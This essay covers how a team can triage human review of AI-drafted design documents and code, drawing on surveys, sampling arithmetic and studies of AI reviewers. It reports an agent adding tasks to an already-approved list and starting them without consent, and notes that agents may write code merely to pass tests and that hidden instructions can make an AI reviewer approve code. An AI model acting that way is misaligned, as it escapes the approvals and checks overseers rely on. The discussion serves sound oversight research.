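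The survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests basing the criteria on what a piece of work does, not on who wrote it. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, a code change that had passed its tests. For simple cleanup, 86% were willing if a person wrote it and 74% if AI did. For changes to concurrency, where several operations run at once and can interfere, the figures were 12% and 11%. The kind of change made a much larger difference than the author. The survey measured stated attitudes about code, and it uses "documentation" to mean routine updates, not designs.

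The criteria below are a matter of judgement. A document gets a full review if the answer to any question is "yes" or "not sure".

| Criterion | Question | Example at the ticket service |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | If this is wrong, will it be hard to undo? | Deleting old orders |
| Trust boundary | Does it change what one part of the system accepts from another part, or from outsiders? | Letting a theatre's own website order refunds |
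| Personal data | Does it collect, copy, share or keep information about people in a new way? | Writing customers' addresses to a log |
| Safety function | Does it affect something that protects people from injury? | The count that keeps a hall within its fire limit |
| Novelty | Is the team building something of this kind for the first time? | Moving to a different payment company |

The payment design would qualify under at least three of these questions, because it handles card details, accepts messages from a payment company and is the team's first attempt at online payment. Asking whether the work is new to the team also covers some risks that nobody thought to list.

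A document that meets none of the criteria still gets a short review if it changes what the system does, for instance by adding a way to sort search results. If it changes nothing that users or other systems rely on, as when an agent updates the guide to an internal report, the team reads it only if it comes up in a random sample. Danjou recommends a similar division for code in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*: deep review for changes that alter behaviour, affect shared interfaces or are hard to undo, a spot check for tidying, and automatic merging for routine updates. He runs a company that sells merging tools, and automatic merging depends on tests that documents don't have.

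Evidence from Meta suggests that stated criteria are better than chance but miss a lot. Before Meta had a risk score, it asked experts to list the parts of the codebase where changes were most dangerous. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with models trained on past outages. Each method could hold back 27.3% of past changes.

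| Method | Outage-causing changes it would have held back |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.3% |
| Parts of the codebase listed by experts | 38% |
| Model that scores files | 56% |
| Model that scores whole changes | 60.8% |

The experts' list would have let through 62% of the changes that caused outages. It also treated every change to a listed file alike, even one that only edited a comment. Asking about a document's content avoids that mistake, but we don't know whether it works better overall.

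Meta's models estimate how likely a change is to cause an outage, while most of the document criteria identify documents in which an error would be serious. Suppose one design has a 2% chance of an error that would take 1,000 hours to repair, and another has a 20% chance of one that would take 10 hours. The expected repair times are 20 hours and 2 hours, so the first design deserves more attention even though it is less likely to be wrong.

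### One week with 100 documents

Suppose a team receives 100 documents a week and divides them as follows. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement.

| Group | Documents | Reading time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 20 | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Short review | 50 | 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Random sample | 3 of 30 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| All | 100 | | 57 hours 40 minutes |

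Fully reviewing all 100 documents would take 200 hours. If each reviewer has 8 hours a week, the team needs 25 reviewers to read everything fully but only about seven with triage. Sorting the documents adds 1 hour 40 minutes, at one minute each.

The team could also divide the same 58 hours equally, which would give every document about 35 minutes. The payment design would get less than a third of the time it gets with triage, and the guide to an internal report would get time it probably doesn't need.

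Nearly 70% of the load comes from the 20 full reviews, so the choice of which documents get a full review affects the load most. If the team moved ten documents from short to full review, the load would rise by almost 17 hours. Stopping sampling would save one hour, but the team would lose its only regular information about the documents nobody otherwise reads.

A team could first apply the criteria for a few weeks while still reviewing everything. If the criteria put 60 documents in the full-review group, they are too broad to help. If reviewers find serious errors in documents that would have gone unread, the criteria are too narrow.

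### Auditing the documents nobody reads

Incidents and complaints reveal only some of the errors in unread documents, and often late. Reading a random sample can show how common errors are before anyone builds from the documents.

Suppose a share q of the unread group has a serious defect. The chance that n randomly chosen documents contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

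(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

If the team reads 300 documents and finds no serious defect, the upper bound on the share of documents with a serious defect is about 1%. If the true share were higher, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%.

A sample of three documents a week takes a long time to reach 300.

| Documents read without finding a serious defect | Time at 3 a week | Time at 30 a week | Upper 95% bound |
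|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 13 weeks | 9 days | 7.4% |
| 156 | 1 year | 5 weeks | 1.9% |
| 300 | almost 2 years | 10 weeks | 1.0% |

In two years the team will probably have switched to new agents, and the older results may no longer apply. It is better to start by reading all 30 documents in the lowest group each week, which takes 10 hours instead of one. If ten weeks pass without a serious defect, the team can reduce the sample to three a week to watch for changes. It should increase the sample again when it adopts a new agent or relaxes a criterion.

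These bounds assume that the auditors notice every serious defect. If they catch only 60% of flawed documents in a test with seeded defects, the bound after 300 clean readings rises from 1% to about 1.7% (1% ÷ 0.6). They may catch even fewer in a 20-minute reading.

A program should draw the sample after the sorting is finished, so that nobody can predict which documents it will pick. If reviewers choose the sample themselves, they will tend to pick documents that look interesting or suspicious, and the formula will no longer apply. Nobody should build from a sampled document until after its audit.

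One serious defect among 39 documents raises the upper bound to about 12%. The team should find out which question failed to catch that document and look for similar ones in the unread group. Like Meta, it can pause automatic passage for one agent or one type of document while the rest continue. Whoever is responsible for unread work needs the authority to order that pause.

### Documents in the wrong group

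A document can look harmless and still do damage, so a category of change is only safe if someone or something checks what each particular change does. Suppose an agent proposes to log complete payment requests so that engineers can trace failed orders. The author describes this as a logging change and answers "no" to every question, but the log would contain customers' names and card details. RADAR's AI reviewer also includes added logging among its safe categories, although it looks for security problems too.

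The author shouldn't make the final choice of group, because a lower group means a shorter wait. The author can answer the questions first, and then a colleague or an AI system can answer them without seeing the author's answers. If the two sets of answers put the document in different groups, it goes into the higher one. A program can also move any document that contains words such as "card", "delete" or "password" into the full-review group. This will catch some harmless documents, but a senior engineer can move them back in a minute.

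Auditors should record whether each sampled document was in the right group and whether it had a serious defect. Misplaced documents are likely to be more common than serious defects, so even a small sample may reveal them. If 4 of 39 sampled documents belonged in a higher group, the criteria or the way people apply them needs attention, even if none of the four has caused harm.

Criteria can also miss a whole type of work. Meta says code changes are the largest cause of its incidents, but configuration changes are another large one, and it has had to build separate models for them. At the ticket service, the criteria might miss a one-line request to raise the number of tickets a customer can buy, because nobody thinks of it as a design document.

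### Split documents and small risks that add up

Authors can split a design into several documents to avoid a full review or get round a length limit. A refund design might arrive as a database note, a schedule, a message format and a guide for staff, each of which could look routine by itself.

Meta's trial shows that authors respond to a threshold. In the group with the extra reviewer and the warning, 9.56% more changes had a final version below the high-risk line. Paraspatki and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may often be one, because authors can lower the score by making a change safer. But they can also lower it without making the work safer, for example by splitting a change in two. In the model Mockus and colleagues studied, the score rose with the number of files and lines in a change, so each half could score lower than the whole.

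Small documents are easier to review, so the team shouldn't discourage splitting. It should put all documents that serve the same decision into the highest review group that any of them needs. The four refund documents would all get a full review because one of them covers sending money to an outside company. The team could also check whether several documents from the same month affect the same part of the system.

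Exceptions weaken a threshold too. During three days of heavy traffic in 2023, Meta held back 26% of changes, but their authors merged a third of them by selecting an approved reason. Mockus and colleagues report no severe outages in those three days, so the exceptions may well have been justified. A team that allows exceptions for documents should count them and include some in its audit.

Even if the sorting is correct, small risks accumulate. In the example, 27 documents go unread every week. If 1% of them have a serious defect, there is a 24% chance that at least one defective document goes unread in any week, and about 14 will go unread in a year. An upper bound of 1% on the rate of serious defects may be acceptable for guides to internal reports but not for documents that affect payments.

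Documents that are each sound can also cause harm in combination. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), from an unnamed large company, lists subtle interactions among the causes of severe incidents. Suppose ten documents each add 5% to the load on the seat-reservation system, which once froze on an opening night. Together they raise the load by 63%, but no review of a single document would catch that. The team needs a running total for each limited resource and should require a full review once the total reaches a set level, however small the latest addition is.

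A team can also gradually lose its understanding of its own system as documents go unread. DX warns that a series of reasonable decisions to skip review can remove one of the main ways engineers learn how a system works and why. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that more shared knowledge may be lost as RADAR covers more changes. At the ticket service, the senior engineer could spend ten minutes a week reading the titles of all the documents that passed unread. She wouldn't find errors inside the documents, but she might notice that three concern a feature she has never heard of.

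## Using AI systems as reviewers

A team that can't read everything may hand some of the reading to an AI reviewer, a system that comments on, approves or rejects an artefact. The risk depends largely on how much of the document a person still sees.

### Four uses

| Use | What the AI reviewer produces | What the human reviewer still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A short account of the document | The summary, and as much of the document as she opens |
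| Commenting before submission | Objections for the author to answer | The whole revised document, but perhaps not the objections |
| Recommending a decision | A verdict with reasons | The verdict, the reasons and the document |
| Deciding alone | An approval or a rejection | Nothing, unless the AI reviewer passes the document on or an audit picks it |

An AI reviewer's summary can omit details that the engineer needs. If she reads only "refunds run nightly" in a summary of the refund design, she can't tell that the draft schedules them for the hour when finance closes its books. Having the AI comment on a draft before submission carries the least risk, because she still reads the whole document. If the AI recommends a verdict, she can still read the document, but the recommendation may anchor her judgement. If the AI reviewer decides alone, as RADAR's does for some of Meta's code, nobody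 else is likely to catch what it misses.

Microsoft developers mostly keep a person involved when they use AI for review. Newman and colleagues found that 79% of those who had used AI for review used it to understand a change, 46% had it write comments and then chose which to post, and 23% let it post comments automatically.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus wants AI reviewers to decide on most code without a person. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, including spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. A person reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function, repair what it finds, and write explanations for anyone who asks. He says that people who read agents' code provide little assurance and can't keep up with the volume. As AI reviewers improve, fewer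 defects remain for people to find, but each human review costs as much as before.

He would therefore have an independent agent review each change. People would step in when the agents are uncertain, when a change is risky or architecturally new, or when the law requires a named person.

The paper has no measurements of its own and relies mainly on agents' progress on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The share of these problems that agents solve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That measures how well agents write fixes, which is a different task from judging someone else's. The benchmark's tests are also lenient. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stronger tests reject 18.6% of the agents' fixes that passed the checked version of the benchmark.

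Monperrus does not separately argue that agents can keep a team aware of its own system. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product, so he was reluctant to let his review agent run by itself.

He proposes requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to approve each change, so that fewer problems are missed. He concedes that a hostile author can hide instructions in the code that tell the AI reviewer to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this. He answers the objection that agents lack architectural judgement by saying that architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews. This limits his conclusion to pull requests. Even if he is right about those, his paper gives people at the ticket service no reason to stop reading its payment design.

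### The argument that the reviewer shares the author's errors

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no specification can only check code against itself, and that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code will tend to miss the same things because both learned from much the same data. Using a different model makes shared misses less likely but doesn't supply the missing specification. The paper recommends writing specifications that a computer can run as tests, and using AI reviewers mainly for structural problems that no test covers.

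Zietsman tested part of this in three small experiments with planted bugs. The first counted against his argument, because Claude found all five textbook errors in every run. The second used industry-specific rules. Comments in the code initially stated each rule, and Claude compared the code with the comment. After he removed the stated rules, Claude found three of the five bugs in every run, a fourth in four of the five runs, and the fifth in none.

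The third experiment gave five new bugs to four AI reviewers, five times each.

| Rule the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When a gas day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical code may come first | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
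| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five runs Claude confidently said the swapped values were the official ones. Using a different model helped with this bug but not with the medical code.

The runnable specifications caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because each targeted a bug its writer already knew about. No people reviewed the code, and an engineer who had never heard of the medical rule would probably have missed that bug too. Five bugs per experiment are too few to give a reliable rate, but they illustrate one kind of miss. The hour when the ticket service's finance department closes its books appears in no training data, so an AI reviewer can find the clash with refunds only if someone gives it that fact.

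### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of defects. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss defects independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the probability that both would miss it if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures the extra overlap and equals the correlation times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

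| Correlation of misses | Defects both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose half of the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while each misses 50% of the hard half. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Even if chance decides who misses which defect within each half, both miss the same 13% of defects, a correlation of about 0.2. Two human reviewers would show this effect too, so some overlap between AI reviewers doesn't prove that their training caused it.

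### Shared errors outside code review

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly using questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one of its datasets, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three wrong answers.

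*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

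These numbers can't be used directly in the formula for missed defects, because choosing an answer and noticing a defect are different tasks. The failure of majority voting also doesn't rule out Monperrus's plan, which would require all the agents to agree, so one correct objection would be enough to stop a change. This rule would also cause more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 9% of sound changes, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 25% of them.

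### Reviews by the same model and by a different one

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how often reviewers missed the same errors in documents as well as code. The 30 texts, all drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, were ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Claude's first review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, including 35 that both found. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two reviews' misses.

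The gain may come from using a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Claude's results varied between rounds of reviews, from 56 errors in one to 37 and 29 in the others. This is hard to reconcile with Monperrus's description of agent reviews as deterministic.

The results differed between code and documents. Song scored reviewers on a scale that combines the share of planted errors they found with the share of their findings that were correct. On code, Claude scored 41% and GPT-5.4 scored 37%. On the tutorials, every reviewer from another developer beat every version of Claude reviewing its own work, with a best score of 42% against Claude's 24.5%. The tutorial results are some of the most relevant evidence for a team that reviews documents, but there were only ten tutorials, and tutorials differ from design documents. The program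 that matched findings to errors also looked for Korean keywords, while many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's correct findings.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming contest problems. The reviewing model could not run the code, and its rewrite replaced the draft.

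| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Here the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether the reviewer and author were different models. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Claude's ten wrong drafts than Claude did, and it introduced errors into 13 correct ones. An author model that could reject bad corrections might have prevented some of those errors. Claude alone was also slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost.

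Song cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models favour text they generated themselves. In the contest, GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 wrong drafts, compared with Claude's 26. The results can't separate such a preference from lack of skill, but any preference GPT-5.5 had for its own work didn't stop it from correcting most of those drafts.

### How often AI reviewers are right

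Shen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer can screen code that already passes its tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework, and could read the code and run their own tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of the changes were wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
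|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. Wrong changes are less common outside this sample. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django changes that passed the usual tests were wrong, or 100 in every 600. At the average rates, an AI reviewer would reject 41 of those 100 wrong changes and 43 of the 500 correct ones. The 59 wrong changes that got through would make up about 11% of the approved changes, compared with 17% before the review.

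These figures may make the AI reviewer look worse than it is. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not have asked for what the failing test checks, so accepting them could be defensible. Without those 32 changes, the study no longer supports its finding that more effort catches more errors. The changes had also already passed one set of tests, so the easiest errors were gone. However, Shen works on a product that uses an AI reviewer in this role, and has little reason to make it look weak.

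Ordinary comments are harder to score. In Song's experiment, only about 20 to 35% of findings matched a planted error, but some of the others may have been real defects. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of the Microsoft developers who answered said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that comments were inaccurate that often. 45% said that, at least half the time, they saw AI comments that the author hadn't engaged with.

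Zietsman cites an industrial study in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from human-written specifications. This is a relative increase in adoption and doesn't show how many defects the reviewer found. Accepted suggestions may also be wrong. One developer described people introducing problems when they changed code in response to AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense.

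### A survey of who relies on AI review

In a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*). The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

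In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. But verifying flagged problems doesn't catch the ones the AI reviewer missed, and only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production. Asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

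The sponsor sells a separate reviewer, so it benefits if companies worry about agents that check their own work. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review get a human reviewer until their record improves.

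### Organisations that stopped reading the code

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM, a security software company, bars people on its AI team from writing or reviewing code. According to StrongDM, people instead define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. Agents then write code and revise it until it behaves as required.

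The scenarios serve as a reviewer. According to notes on the method, titled *Software Factory paradigm*, the team stores them outside the codebase so that agents can't write code merely to pass them. The team measures how often observed runs would satisfy a user, instead of counting passed tests. Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that agents have also built replicas of outside services such as Slack and Jira, and that the team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against them.

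Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder but doesn't rule out shared errors. If agents misunderstand how an outside service handles an expired login, the product and the replica may both contain the same mistake, and every scenario will pass. The method also isn't cheap. McCarthy's benchmark is at least $1,000 a day in AI usage per engineer, or $20,000 in a month of 20 working days.

At OpenAI, a small team used the company's Codex agents to build an internal product with no manually written code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the product had daily internal users and external testers, and estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* reports that the team also did without human code review. According to ypyl's summary, *Harness Engineering* (2026), automatic rules enforced the structure of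 the code instead, and agents tested and merged changes. Lopopolo said in an interview with Tessl that the team came to trust the quality of the code out of necessity, when a third engineer joined and changes arrived faster than the team could review them. That explains why the team stopped reviewing the code, but it isn't evidence that the code was sound.

Outsiders have mostly commented on the approach. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, saw a demonstration at StrongDM before the company published its method. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the approach upsets how we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a response to OpenAI's account published on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, says that a good set of automatic controls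 should direct human input to where it matters most. Newman and colleagues mention online criticism of the quality of code such factories have published. They also note that guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project require human review of every pull request.

A demonstration can show that the method produces working software, but not how many defects get through or whether people reading the code would have caught them. Even if the method works well for code, any gap in the specifications and scenarios, such as a missing rule for partial refunds, carries over into the software.

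### Choosing and testing an AI reviewer

A strong model from another developer is a reasonable reviewer for a design that Claude drafted, given Song's results on tutorials. A small, cheap model from another developer is not a reasonable choice, because Song's lightweight reviewer did no better overall than Claude did reviewing its own work. The contest results suggest letting the author reject the reviewer's corrections.

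An AI reviewer should have its own brief, with the requirements and a specific task, such as tracing every case in which money moves. It doesn't need the conversation that produced the draft, though removing that conversation may not help much, since Song found only a small difference that could have been chance. Developers at Microsoft thought highly of running several agents or passes, but some said that these sometimes caught the same issues. Giving each one a separate task may reduce the repetition.

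Access to evidence beyond the author's text is probably worth more. At the ticket service, this would include the existing checkout code, records of past failures and finance's timetable. Zietsman's accidental test with comments in the code shows that an AI reviewer can easily spot a broken rule when given the rule. But evidence doesn't guarantee a good review. The models Shen and colleagues tested had the whole codebase and still accepted about half or more of the wrong changes.

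The team can also require proof for each finding. For code, this could be a failing test. For a document, the reviewer could quote the passage and the source that contradicts it. To report an omission, it could describe a concrete case that the document doesn't settle, such as a customer who returns one ticket out of four. This would make findings quicker to check, which matters because 28% of the developers at Microsoft said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. It should also expose false claims that a tool lacks features it really has, a common mistake among Song's reviewers from other developers. Nobody has measured whether such a rule helps, and it could suppress a correct suspicion that the reviewer can't prove. The reviewer could list unproven concerns separately, where they don't block approval.

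Finally, the team should measure the AI reviewer's miss rate with seeded defects, as it does for people. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and the test is cheap. The Opus reviews by Shen and colleagues cost about 9 cents each on average, though long documents would cost more. The most useful number is the share of the senior engineer's misses that the AI reviewer catches, which the team can measure by giving both the same seeds. Suppose that out of 80 seeds the AI reviewer misses 36, the engineer misses 32, and both miss 24. The AI reviewer catches 55% of all the seeds but only 8 of the 32 that the engineer missed, or 25%. The team should use the 25% to decide how much safety the AI reviewer adds to the engineer's reading, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

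## Reviewing specifications and design documents drafted by agents

In spec-driven development, an agent drafts a specification, and a person corrects and approves it before an agent plans the work and writes the code. The alternative is to ask an agent for a feature in one sentence and then correct the code it returns. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, gives the example of asking an agent to add photo sharing to an app. Given only that request, the agent has to guess the file formats, the size limit and who may delete a photo, whereas a four-sentence specification settles all three. The guide describes four phases (specify, plan, implement and validate), with a person reviewing the result of each.

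Teams keep the specification for different lengths of time. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found that some tools use it for a single task, others keep it for later changes, and one had an experimental approach in which people edit only the specification and code is generated from it. An unnoticed error does more damage the longer the team keeps the specification, because later agents build from it too.

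### An earlier text to review, and more of it

In a few seconds, a reviewer at a ticket service can read "refund a quarter of the booking fee" in a specification and object before anyone builds it. Finding the same decision in the code takes longer. But the specification adds to her total reading unless it lets her read less of the code.

Agents can produce a lot of extra text. When Böckeler asked Kiro, Amazon's spec-driven tool, to fix a small bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria (conditions the result must meet to count as correct). GitHub's Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a modest feature that she would rather have reviewed code. The agent also mistook its own notes on existing code for a new specification and duplicated that code. She tried both tools in September 2025, and they have changed since.

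Whether early reading saves time depends on how long a late correction takes. Suppose the engineer takes 30 minutes to read a specification, one in five specifications has a serious error, and she catches half of those errors. If each catch saves six hours of rework and repeated review, the reading saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 360 = 36 minutes on average, barely more than the 30 minutes it takes. If an agent can redo the work in an hour, the reading saves only 6 minutes. Early reading is then worthwhile mainly for errors that would get through the tests and reach customers, such as a missing rule for partial refunds.

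### How practitioners write and read specifications

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make spec-driven tools, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and 92% of the files were first added in 2026. Most of their file analysis covers 266 popular repositories where people had kept working on their specifications.

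Eighteen of the 21 practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable. Users of the tools mentioned less debugging and longer tasks with less supervision. However, participants couldn't separate this benefit from simultaneous improvements in the models. One team compared the method with direct prompting and wrote on Reddit that it "couldn't prove it improved the code". Its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long.

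The researchers suggest that the benefit may come from making developers decide what they want before they hand over the work. In that case, a developer who lets the agent write the specification and then skims it would lose much of that benefit.

Fourteen participants mentioned the cost of tokens or models, and ten mentioned extra time. They disagreed about review. Five, four of them toolmakers, said the work took less effort to review and understand. Six, five of them users, reported a heavier review load or larger changes. Two people reported both. Toolmakers have a stake in the method, but most of them also leave implementation detail out of their specifications, so they have less to read. An estimated 78% of the files in the 266 repositories include such detail, often naming particular functions or files. This detail adds to the reading and goes out of date when the code changes.

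Seven participants read specifications in full, seven read them partially or skimmed them, and five left most of the review to other agents. Close reading matters most for people who approve a specification and then let agents build with little supervision. The paper's appendices list ten participants who worked this way. Only three read specifications in full, three read them partially, three mostly delegated the reading, and the appendices don't classify the tenth.

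The public record shows little human discussion either. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of specifications, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. People may discuss specifications in meetings or chats, which leave no trace in a repository.

The interviews give some reason to start with the acceptance criteria, and to read them even when there isn't time for the rest. Of the eleven participants who personally set or checked the acceptance criteria or the tests, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The sample is small, and other differences between the groups may explain the result.

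### What approval at every stage changed

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied the logs of a stricter process, in which a person approves the decision, the specification, the plan and the task list before work moves on. Before each approval, a reviewing subagent (a separate AI agent that the main one calls) checks the draft against a fixed list of defects. The main agent must fix any defect marked as blocking before it hands over the draft. The study covers nine features in seven projects, including a numerical solver, two books and the paper itself.

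The subagent's first review reported a blocking defect in 15 of the 20 documents for which reports survive, including all four specifications. The most common blocking defects were technical claims with no proof, acceptance criteria that were a matter of opinion, and checks that nobody could run as written. Only 5 of the subagent's 111 reports were clean, although its instructions describe a clean report as the usual result. Nobody checked how many of its 508 findings were real defects, so some of the work may have been unnecessary.

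The effect of the human approvals is harder to judge, because Abdo and Brom don't count the drafts they rejected or altered. In one failed approval they describe, the main agent asked them whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an unclear reply as consent, and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The subagent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes, without asking. Abdo and Brom later ordered it to undo the replacement. They suggest that software outside the model should require approval for tasks added later, but they have not tested this.

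Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, ran every case themselves and had no comparison cases without approvals. Claude Code, the agent they were studying, wrote the logs and later analysed them under their direction. The study shows how approvals can fail, but it doesn't measure how many defects they prevent.

### False correctness

In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) use the term "false correctness" for AI-generated work that looks right at first glance but is hard to validate in its context. One of the five practitioners interviewed for the paper described such code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were there. On one of his projects, AI-generated changes piled up for months without enough review, and the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature.

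One participant, a software architect and chief technology officer, estimated that reviewing a feature by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. This ratio compares two phases of AI-assisted work, so it doesn't show that review takes longer than it did before AI. It would rise if agents became faster and reviewers kept the same pace. The same participant said that two thirds of the time now goes into refining specifications.

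These are one person's estimates, and they are about code. The five participants came from a survey of one institution's alumni. One of them was Strässle, who became a co-author after Stolze had settled the themes.

The participants' teams responded by spreading supervision across written guidance for the agent, automatic checks and human judgement, an approach Stolze and Strässle call layered supervision. One engineer wants every important rule enforced automatically, which would leave people to judge what a program can't. Reviewers would still need to catch specifications in which each sentence sounds reasonable but the whole is wrong.

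### A specification for retrying payments

Suppose an agent drafts the following specification for the ticket service.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers lose their seats when the payment company doesn't answer. The checkout should try again before giving up. |
| Retry | If no answer arrives within 10 seconds, the checkout sends the charge again, up to three times. |
| Reference | Each attempt has its own reference number, so that staff can tell attempts apart in the log. |
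| Success | The checkout confirms the order when any attempt succeeds. |
| Failure | If no attempt succeeds, the checkout releases the seats and tells the customer that they have not paid. |
| Assumption | If the payment company receives the same charge twice, it takes the money only once. |
| Rejected alternative | Ask the payment company what happened to the first attempt before sending another. This would slow down the checkout. |
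| Acceptance test | The first attempt gets no answer and the second succeeds. The customer has one confirmed order. |

The draft contains an error that would charge some customers twice. The engineer can look for it in seven steps: state the decision, read the requirements and assumptions, trace the claims, look for omissions, test the alternatives, question the author and try concrete cases. Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The closest evidence is a 1995 experiment that Abdo and Brom cite. In it, people inspecting requirements found more faults when they looked for specific kinds of defect than when they used a general checklist or no method.

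### Start with the decision and the requirements

The engineer first writes one sentence stating the decision she is being asked to approve. In this case, the decision is whether the checkout may retry a charge when it doesn't know if the first one worked. The draft's stated purpose, to stop customers losing their seats, doesn't mention this uncertainty. If she can't find the decision in a longer document, she can return the document to its author under the rules for submissions.

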